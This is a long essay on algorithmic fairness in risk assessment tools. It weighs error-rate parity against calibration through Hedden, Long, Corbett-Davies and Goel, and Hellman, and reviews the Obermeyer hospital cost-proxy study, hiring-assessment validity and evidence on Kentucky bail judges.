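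Hedden admits that rooms are not much like races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and the room has no effect on the coin. He also thinks that real groups with equal base rates would probably have similar spreads of risk. These concessions don't affect his case against the claim that all fair predictors have equal error rates. But they are compatible with a more modest claim, that equal error rates are necessary for certain groups or certain kinds of prediction. *People are not coins* (2022), a direct reply to Hedden, argues along these lines that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

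A coin's label gives the chance for that very coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what happened to other people with similar records, and someone chose which similarities to count. Hedden partly anticipates this difference. He imagines that a well-calibrated algorithm predicts reoffending from ordinary personal features, and that the people it scores are then randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but again nobody has been wronged because of their room. This is convincing mainly because the rooms are assigned at random after the scoring, which is not true of race. The coin case shows that equal error rates aren't part of what fairness means in general, but it doesn't settle whether fairness requires them between Black and white defendants.

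### What could the wrongly flagged person complain about?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, comes closer to the COMPAS dispute by asking what complaint people in the worse-off group have when false positive rates are unequal. He imagines a teacher grading two discussion sections in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, and Section 2 has the reverse. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in each section 80% of those Bs are right. The wrong Bs go to 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in Section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

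Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the same teacher would have read the same paper by the same rubric in Section 1. He generalises:

1. A higher false positive rate doesn't give members of a group any reason to wish they had been in the other group.
2. If a disparity gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If no member has a complaint based on the disparity, the disparity isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to them.

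In a variation, the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which only 75% are right. Section 1's false positive rate rises to 15%, still well below Section 2's 40%. Filbert now has reason to be glad he is in Section 2, even though comparing the rates would suggest that Section 2 is treated worse.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what we hold fixed. Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section. But if one rubric misgrades 40% of the A papers in Section 2 and only 10% in Section 1, the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers. A student who knows only that he will deserve an A has some reason to want to be in the group whose good work is easier to recognise. Long measures risk relative to what the teacher can see, while a defender of error-rate parity measures it relative to what the student deserves. Long suspects that the second view comes from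 cases without uncertainty. If an organiser knows that 150 people are fit for a trip and has 120 places, everyone should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A judge can't hold such a lottery because she doesn't know which defendants are harmless.

Long also notes that if the scores are accurate and base rates differ, a judge can equalise false positive rates only by using a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, or a higher one for the other group. For bail, that means detaining fewer Black defendants, which many people would welcome. But suppose an office used the same scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the rates would then mean setting a higher threshold for Black applicants, so some would be refused money that white applicants at the same risk received.

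This is a strong argument against requiring equal false positive rates in general, but a weaker one against requiring them only where a false positive means jail. Long replies that there may be a better reason for the same reform. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, judges should need stronger grounds to detain them, whatever the base rates are.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

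The statistical fact behind both Hedden's and Long's examples is called infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain it with a judge who detains anyone above a certain risk. If detaining someone does harm c and preventing a crime does good b, detaining a person with risk r does more good than harm when r × b is greater than c, which means r is above c/b. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the threshold is 50%.

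Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group, that each has a risk of either 60% or 20%, and that the judge knows which. Group A has 50 people at each level, while Group B has 20 at the higher level and 80 at the lower. The judge applies the 50% threshold to everyone:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detained | 50, of whom 20 would not reoffend | 20, of whom 8 would not reoffend |
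| Released | 50, of whom 10 would reoffend | 80, of whom 16 would reoffend |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

Two people with the same risk get the same treatment, but the false positive rate is three times as high in Group A as in Group B. To raise Group B's rate to 33%, the judge would have to detain 20 of its low-risk members while releasing everyone in Group A with the same 20% risk. To lower Group A's rate to 11%, she would have to release 33 of its 50 high-risk members while detaining every high-risk member of Group B.

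The name refers to the marginal case, the person right at the threshold. If the judge is stricter with one group, the least risky person she detains from that group will be less risky than the least risky person she detains from the other. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it changes with the mix of people even when the judge's standard stays the same.

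Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. They acknowledge that a single risk threshold may be wrong if errors harm one group more than another, or if a decision has wider effects, as when lending shapes the long-run distribution of wealth. Their argument also depends on risk being a good reason to jail someone, which Green disputes. It does show that unequal error rates don't by themselves reveal a double standard.

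### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts much of this but still thinks error rates matter. She distinguishes deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. In her example, a mother finds a bat in her house, and the doctor recommends rabies shots for her baby. He thinks it very unlikely that the bat infected the baby, but untreated rabies is fatal. What we should do depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities. Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns how far to believe a score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act on it.

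She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, to see how a system balances the two kinds of error. English law has a maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this maxim to white defendants but convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities would clearly be discriminating. COMPAS can appear to do something similar, by treating wrongful jailing as a less serious mistake when the person is Black. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and about 0.5 for white defendants.

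Hellman says this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence there is against the members of each group. In the example above, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.2, even though the judge weighed the two errors the same way for everyone. So she treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, but doesn't claim that they are unfair in themselves.

She is suspicious for two reasons. The data may be wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, for instance if police are quicker to arrest its members, or using accurate data may compound an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them adds to the harm someone else did to them. When the ratios differ between groups with a history of discrimination, Hellman thinks an institution has another reason to spend money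 on checking its data, and to hesitate before using even accurate data.

Someone who knew that the base rates differed would have both of these worries without computing any ratio. The ratio adds a measure of the consequences, in mistakes about actual people. Long also concedes that if a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistake may do more damage than the last, which would justify a higher threshold for the whole group.

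Neither Hedden nor Long denies that a disparity can be evidence of unfairness. Hedden says its strength as evidence depends on the background population, including the mix of clear and unclear cases. But the metric can't show what caused the disparity. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both have unequal error rates across racial groups but provoke different moral reactions. Error-rate parity classifies both as unfair, and causal tests don't distinguish them either, because race influences the output of both.

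### Why calibration isn't enough

The coin case doesn't count against calibration, and calibration also has a positive argument in its favor. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and that judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8 or above. A Black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being a false positive, compared with 20% for a white defendant. In effect, the judges apply a lower risk threshold to Black defendants, which is the double standard that infra-marginality makes hard to detect from error rates.

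Corbett-Davies and Goel report a real case of this in Broward County, where fewer than 50% of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five, so a judge who detained everyone who scored seven or higher would jail some women while releasing more dangerous men. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women, but other conceptions of fairness forbid taking sex into account. Hedden says he would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership if it conflicted with calibration.

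But a tool can be calibrated and still treat people terribly. Without looking at any forms, the benefits office could give every applicant in Group A a score of 0.5 and every applicant in Group B a score of 0.2, the base rates of the two groups. Half of the people who score 0.5 and a fifth of those who score 0.2 have made an error, so the scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. If the office investigated everyone above 0.4, it would investigate all of Group A and nobody in Group B.

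Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could do something similar through redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, without recording anyone's race. Suppose a mostly minority neighbourhood has 100 loan applicants, half with a 5% chance of default and half with a 35% chance. A bank that ignores income and credit history can score them all at 20%, and 20 of them will default, as predicted. If majority and minority applicants within the neighbourhood default at the same rate, the score is calibrated. A bank that lends only to people below 15% will then turn away all 100, including 50 who were very likely to repay. An inexperienced designer who left out the same information without bad intentions would get the same result.

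An auditor has to ask what information the tool ignored and whether using it would have separated the good risks from the bad, because checking calibration more carefully won't reveal the problem. Long says the rejected applicants could complain either that the bank exposed them to more risk of error than necessary or that it chose this method in order to make their group worse off. The first complaint doesn't depend on comparing groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses such complaints but leaves open whether "fairness" is the right word for them, and Hellman doubts that people have a right to the most accurate tool available.

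She also doubts that unequal accuracy is always unfair to the group with the less accurate scores. If an exam measures men's knowledge less reliably than women's, we need to know whether it gives men better or worse grades than they deserve before we can say it is unfair to them. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* goes further and raises the possibility that violating calibration is not always unfair either, and that neither calibration nor error-rate parity defines fairness.

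### Equal chances for every group

If fairness does require equal error rates, we still have to decide which groups should have equal rates. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, consider the most general answer. They call a procedure group-fair if people who deserve the same treatment have the same chance of getting it, whatever morally arbitrary group they belong to. A group is morally arbitrary if the trait that defines it doesn't affect what a person deserves. For criminal trials, this resembles the view of the philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants facing similar charges.

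The proof assumes that a trial is deterministic, meaning that the full facts of the case settle the verdict in advance. These facts include the evidence, but also things like a witness's tone of voice or whether the judge is hungry. Defendants then fall into two groups, those whose facts lead to conviction and those whose facts lead to acquittal. If the trial is imperfect, at least one of these groups contains both innocent and guilty people. If there are innocent defendants in both groups, some are certain to be convicted and others are certain to be acquitted, though they all deserve the same verdict. Since the sorting doesn't match innocence, it is morally arbitrary by definition, and the trial is unfair to one of the groups. If the mistakes all favour the guilty, the same argument applies to guilty defendants. Only a perfect trial, a rule that convicts or acquits everyone, or a verdict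 by lottery avoids this result.

The result depends heavily on requiring fairness to every logically possible group, even a group of one. The group in the proof is in effect "people against whom the evidence happened to look bad", which no auditor would think to check. Cangiotti and Loi accept that a trial can have equal error rates for men and women and still convict the guilty more often than the innocent. So they have shown that an idea of what people deserve isn't enough to tell us which groups should have equal rates, but not that equality between race or sex groups is unattainable. They would rather look for a separate theory of which groups matter than drop group fairness and simply try to reduce mistakes. The reply to Hedden also needs such a theory to explain why race is different from a room.

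### What a pass is worth on each view

Hedden and Long think calibration is the best candidate for a requirement, though Hedden qualifies this with "perhaps" and Long assumes that the decision maker has already chosen appropriate thresholds. On their view, a calibrated tool avoids one way of treating groups unequally, but the benefits office's two-score tool would also pass this test. They think passing error-rate parity meets no requirement at all. Someone who thinks error-rate parity is required for certain groups would value that pass much more, but would have to say which groups and why. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, offers another way to keep both requirements, which is to modify equalized odds and predictive parity so that they become compatible. A tool could then pass the ordinary version of either test and still fail the modified one.

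Hellman treats an error-rate comparison as evidence. That evidence is more useful when a tool fails, because the failure gives an institution a reason to examine its data and the history behind them. The institution still has that reason when the tool passes, since biased records can also produce equal error ratios.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the standard definitions are often poor diagnostics and poor design targets. If an auditor knows that the groups have different distributions of risk, as in the example of the judge, she should expect an accurate tool with a single threshold to fail error-rate parity, and be surprised if it passes. A pass might mean that someone had set different thresholds to reflect the greater harm that detention does to one group, which Long would allow. It might also mean that the judge was detaining 20 low-risk people in Group B to make the error rates match.

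## Can a system pass while predicting the wrong thing?

The judge in the infra-marginality example knew each defendant's risk of reoffending. Real courts have only records, which list arrests. Before anyone can train a model or compute an error rate, someone has to pick a recorded quantity for the model to predict, called the target variable. It stands in for what the decision maker cares about, which social scientists call the construct. For a bail tool, the construct is crime and the target is usually a new arrest. A college might want to admit people who will do well as students but predict their first-year grades instead.

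Error-rate parity and calibration both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. For a tool that predicts arrest, a "false positive" is a flagged person with no recorded arrest, whatever that person did. If the records are wrong more often about one group than another, both metrics will be misleading. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so it avoids this problem but can't show whether a tool predicts anything.

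### Equal on arrests, unequal on offences

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 in each group will commit an offence. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 400 of its offenders but only 200 of Group B's. They never arrest anyone who hasn't offended. A tool flags 70% of the offenders in each group, whether or not the police will catch them:

| | Group A | Group B |
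| --- | --- | --- |
| Offend, arrested | 400, of whom 280 flagged | 200, of whom 140 flagged |
| Offend, not arrested | 100, of whom 70 flagged | 300, of whom 210 flagged |
| Don't offend | 500, of whom 110 flagged | 500, of whom 30 flagged |
| False positive rate, against arrests | 180 of 600 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| False positive rate, against offences | 110 of 500 (22%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

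The tool exactly satisfies error-rate parity when errors are measured against arrests. But among people who commit no offence, those in Group A are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. An auditor who has only the arrest records can't detect this disparity, because people in the second and third rows look the same in those records.

Equalizing false positive rates measured against arrests can even create the disparity. An earlier version of the tool might have flagged 50 of the 500 people who don't offend in each group, an actual false positive rate of 10% in both. Measured against arrests, its rates would be 120 of 600 (20%) in Group A and 260 of 800 (32.5%) in Group B, because flagged offenders who were never arrested count as false positives and Group B has more of them. The tool would therefore look biased against Group B. If an office tried to correct this by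 flagging 60 more people who don't offend in Group A and 20 fewer in Group B, it would produce the results in the table above.

Calibration has the same problem. In this example, an offender has an 80% chance of arrest in Group A and a 40% chance in Group B. If a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of arrest in both groups, it means a 25% chance of an offence in Group A and a 50% chance in Group B.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think that arrest records are likely to be biased against Black people because of over-policing. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, accurate data on when and where crimes occur don't exist and never will.

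### Predicting cost instead of illness

Researchers can make a check in medicine that they can't make in criminal justice, because hospitals keep several kinds of records on the same patient. Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool, which Wang and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro. They had the tool's scores, inputs and target variable along with the patients' health records, a combination outside researchers seldom get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

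The tool used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and his co-authors checked the scores against costs and found them well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. They then compared health instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

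So the tool was calibrated for cost but not for illness. The results differed because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

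Checking for demographic parity would have been misleading here. Black patients were 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many people the bias affected. They replaced the white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation swapped patients and didn't retrain a model. When Obermeyer and colleagues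 trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for one that predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, which is a large effect but much smaller than the one in the simulation.

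Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

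Critics of fairness metrics can fairly cite this case, because the tool passed a calibration test while, in Ragnedda and Ruiu's phrase, "competently predicting the wrong thing". People who use the metrics can cite it too, because researchers found and measured the fault by comparing groups, and showed in the same way how much the new target helped. But the comparison worked only because the researchers had a second outcome to compare with and doubted the first. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the proxy represents the underlying goal.

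Counting chronic conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either. Hospitals want to know who would benefit most from the programme, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume it is the people with the greatest needs. The finding is still convincing because many different measures of illness agree. Psychologists would call this evidence about validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the idea to predictive tools and turns it into questions for an organisation to discuss when deciding whether and how to build one.

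### Hiring tools that may predict very little

The hospital tool at least predicted cost well, but some hiring tools may not be good at predicting anything an employer cares about. Vendors sell software that claims to infer a candidate's personality or future performance from a résumé, a recorded video interview, or a game such as pumping up a virtual balloon and deciding when to stop. Narayanan sees little connection between such tasks and any job-related skill, and calls the products "elaborate random number generators".

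The best-controlled evidence on résumés comes from Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022). *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* examines Humantic AI and Crystal, two systems that produce personality scores from text. It tests whether each system gives the same person the same score twice, since a measure that fails this can't be valid, but not whether the scores predict performance. A standard text on psychological measurement treats a reliability of 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Both systems gave substantially different profiles depending on whether they read a candidate's résumé or LinkedIn page, and Crystal often changed its scores when the same résumé was in plain text instead of a PDF. Several similar products also use DiSC, a personality assessment whose own publisher warns against using it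 to screen applicants.

The evidence on video is thinner. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested Retorio, a Munich company that rates personality from video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that wearing glasses could affect the assessment. Narayanan adds that the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf digitally inserted behind the candidate. A bookshelf can't change anyone's personality, so at least part of the score was spurious, though this doesn't prove that all of it was. In a similar test, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who worked with Rhea and colleagues, found that automated phone-interview software gave "English competency" scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

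Wang and colleagues, however, cite AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81 across industries for HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews and assessments. (The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) If these figures are right, HireVue's assessments do better than guessing. But HireVue trains its models on people employers have already hired, who may differ from applicants. The target also varies by job. It might be a salesperson's sales or a tutor's average rating from clients, and client ratings can reflect bias. As of August 2025, Narayanan knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of validity, although bias audits had become standard practice.

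### What a random number generator passes

If the benefits office replaced its tool with one that ignores the paperwork and flags 35% of applicants at random, the new tool would satisfy demographic parity, because on average it would flag 350 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. It would also satisfy error-rate parity, because it would flag 35% of the people with errors in each group (175 of 500 in Group A and 70 of 200 in Group B) and 35% of the people without errors (175 of 500 in Group A and 280 of 800 in Group B). The same is true of any tool that flags people at random, because neither their group nor whether they made errors affects their chance of being flagged.

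The original tool also issued 700 flags, and 490 were right, compared with 245 of the random ones. The original failed demographic parity and had a fourfold gap in false positive rates, so by these two definitions the office has made its system fairer, even though random flags are useless. A tool that was wrong about everyone would also have equal error rates. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100%, and the programme still went ahead.

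Predictive parity does better in this example, because a tool that flags people at random fails it. Random flags are correct as often as the group's base rate, so 50% are correct in Group A and 20% in Group B. If the base rates were equal, the random tool would satisfy predictive parity too. Calibration in the strict sense requires, for example, that 90% of people who score 0.9 be true cases. Scores drawn at random would fail that test, but a tool that gave everyone their group's base rate would pass.

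Choosing at random isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries for scarce goods such as college places, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. An employer could openly hold a similar lottery. With a worthless assessment, applicants have to work out how to get a good score from a machine, which Narayanan thinks demeans them. He also notes that this burden falls mainly on people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres, an inequality that no metric for a single system will detect.

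A bookshelf can push scores from tools like Retorio's in a consistent direction, so the scores aren't literally random. A parity test could reveal this if one group had more bookshelves than another. If the groups had similar numbers of bookshelves, the tool would pass even though having one still raised a person's score.

### Which failures could a fairness metric detect?

Raji and colleagues say that much of the debate about AI rests on a "functionality assumption", the unstated belief that deployed systems work. Fairness researchers often try to balance fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the accurate model was worth having. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and found systems that attempted impossible tasks, systems with bad data or design, and vendors who exaggerated what their systems could do. In Michigan, the MIDAS system falsely flagged more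 than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

Raji and her co-authors want to ask first whether a product works, because if it doesn't, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms. Audits of hiring tools tend instead to check for an impact ratio of 80%, and they rarely mention validation. American employers have to defend a test as job-related only after someone has shown a disparity, so an employer using a random tool with a good ratio may never have to show in a discrimination case that the tool works. Raji and her co-authors admit that "working" is hard to define, and that some failures hit particular groups harder, which is a reason to keep measuring disparities in broken systems too.

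Wang and colleagues make a broader case against what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then deciding about that person on the basis of the prediction. They raise seven objections, and a fairness metric can address only some of them:

| Objection | Example | Could a fairness metric detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra support won't keep her | No. This takes evidence of what happens with and without the intervention |
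| The target isn't what matters | Cost instead of illness | Only with a better measure of the outcome, and only if the mismatch differs by group |
| The training data don't match the setting | Some courts use a bail tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Sometimes. Local outcomes would show that the scores are too high, but they could be equally too high for every group |
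| The outcome is hard to predict | The company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for a sepsis tool, and outside researchers found 0.63 | No, if the tool is equally poor for every group. Ordinary accuracy tests would show it |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS's false positive rates | Yes, but not the cause |
| People can't contest decisions | Defendants can't correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses | No |
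| People adapt to the tool | Applicants fill their résumés with keywords from the job advert | Only if some groups do it more successfully and the auditor has later outcomes |

The first objection applies even to a tool with accurate predictions and a sensible target. One model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because doctors were sending the patients with asthma to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model's scores to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' risk low. The model could still have had identical error rates for every racial group on past records.

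Wang and her co-authors examined eight deployed systems, including COMPAS, ImpactPro and HireVue's assessments, and reported evidence of all seven problems in each. Their evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and problem, and they attribute this to secretive vendors and a lack of published research. They concluded that such systems should be considered illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid each problem.

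They also argue that technical changes can't easily fix any of the seven. The hospital tool is a problem for that claim because changing its target removed 84% of the excess illness at a given score. They could reply that some mismatch always remains and that the revised tool still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. To check that assumption, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

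## Does parity in the scores carry over to what happens to people?

Suppose a tool predicts the right outcome and meets the fairness definition its owner chose. A judge or a bank still decides whether to jail someone or refuse a loan, using a threshold that somebody picked, and that decision changes what happens to the person next. When problems arise at any of these later stages, defenders of fairness metrics can reply that a better-designed metric could measure that stage too. That reply is stronger for some stages than for others.

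### Kentucky's bail judges

In June 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Pretrial officers answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each defendant, including past convictions and missed court dates, and added up the points for a score from 0 to 24. If a defendant scored below 14, the state now recommended release without money bail.

Many judges ignored the recommendation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

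In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson tracked bail and release rates before and after the change and found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In a passage Narayanan quotes, she attributes this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release.

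A gap can therefore open up without any judge treating two defendants differently because of race. Suppose everyone in a state has the same low score, and judges in both of its counties used to give 30% of defendants lenient bail, meaning no money bail. After the reform, the rural judge gives it to 60% and the urban judge to 40%:

| | Rural county | Urban county | Whole state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
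| White defendants given lenient bail | 540 of 900 | 200 of 500 | 740 of 1,400 (53%) |
| Black defendants given lenient bail | 60 of 100 | 200 of 500 | 260 of 600 (43%) |

The racial gap was zero before the reform and is now about 10 points, although the tool gave everyone the same score and each judge was even-handed.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measured the effect in Kentucky more precisely. Judges could already see a defendant's risk level before June 2011, so the main change that month was the recommendation. The study covered 142,089 bail decisions and compared cases that scored below 14, which now came with a recommendation, with higher-risk cases, which didn't. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, from about 30% for both groups.

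Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail if judges had followed the recommendations. The actual gap was 9.3 points. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the reform differently, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, which fits Stevenson's explanation. On average, judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation. Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright speculates that they may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover in more racially mixed places. However, the link between caseload and response is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural.

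A revised version, Albright (2025), focuses on the overall effect of the recommendations and no longer includes the racial comparison among its main findings. Stevenson's study supports the result, but it covers the same reform in the same state, so it isn't an independent replication.

The reply about better metrics works well here. An auditor can compare bail decisions instead of scores, which is how both researchers found the gap. But she can do this only after judges have started using the tool, so a vendor can't include it in a test before the sale. She also has to compare decisions across the whole state, since each county in the example above would pass on its own.

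### Should people have to follow the score?

Some evidence supports the view that Kentucky should have made its recommendations binding. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed release recommendations more often. The judges who followed them most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, and the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate.

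The evidence from sentencing is more mixed. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, and that adopting the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In their simulations, strict adherence would have incarcerated fewer people but lengthened young defendants' sentences. Narayanan interprets the judges' departures partly as mercy, because young people are less culpable and the tool did not account for that. Stevenson and Doleac warn that an algorithm with less bias in its scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use" (quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026).

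Discretion can also narrow a gap. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a county where child-protection teams meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care, but was free to ignore it. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, though the estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, also fell, and that result was statistically significant.

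Without the tool, workers investigated low-risk Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children with similar scores. With it, the two rates were comparable. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to reconsider a stereotype. The racial finding is based on only 170 Black children, split between high and low scores and between the two arms of the trial, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. With the tool, workers didn't investigate more high-scoring children than without it, which suggests that they combined the score with what they knew about the family's current situation.

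The effects of a risk assessment can also wear off. In a large Texas county, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a new risk assessment cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no longer than two months. An audit of decisions made in the first month would not have reflected how the court made decisions after that.

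### How much risk justifies jail?

Even if every judge followed the tool, someone would still have to decide how risky a person must be before a court jails them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoid that choice in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a simulation based on bail cases in New York City. Courts learn how defendants behave only if they release them, so the simulation starts with lenient judges, who release more people and so leave more outcomes on record. It uses a model to pick the riskiest of the people they released and counts them as jailed until the jailing rate matches that of stricter judges, then compares the results with those of the stricter judges.

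According to the summary that Narayanan quotes, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues say the choice between less crime and less jailing depends on the preferences of judges and society, but that the model would improve on current practice either way.

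In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure those preferences. They asked people to imagine being in jail and being the victim of a crime, and to say how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days, and a serious assault with a month. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson report that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and that this group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

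On those answers, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one serious assault on average. But in studies of COMPAS, only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who are dangerous enough to detain.

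Answers varied widely around the median, though. According to Carter's blog post about the survey, a serious assault was as bad as six months in jail at the 75th percentile of answers, and three and a half years at the 90th. If harm grows in proportion to time, the first answer would justify a month's detention at a risk of one in 6 (17%), and the second at one in 42 (2.4%). So roughly one respondent in ten gave an answer that would justify jailing COMPAS's highest-risk group.

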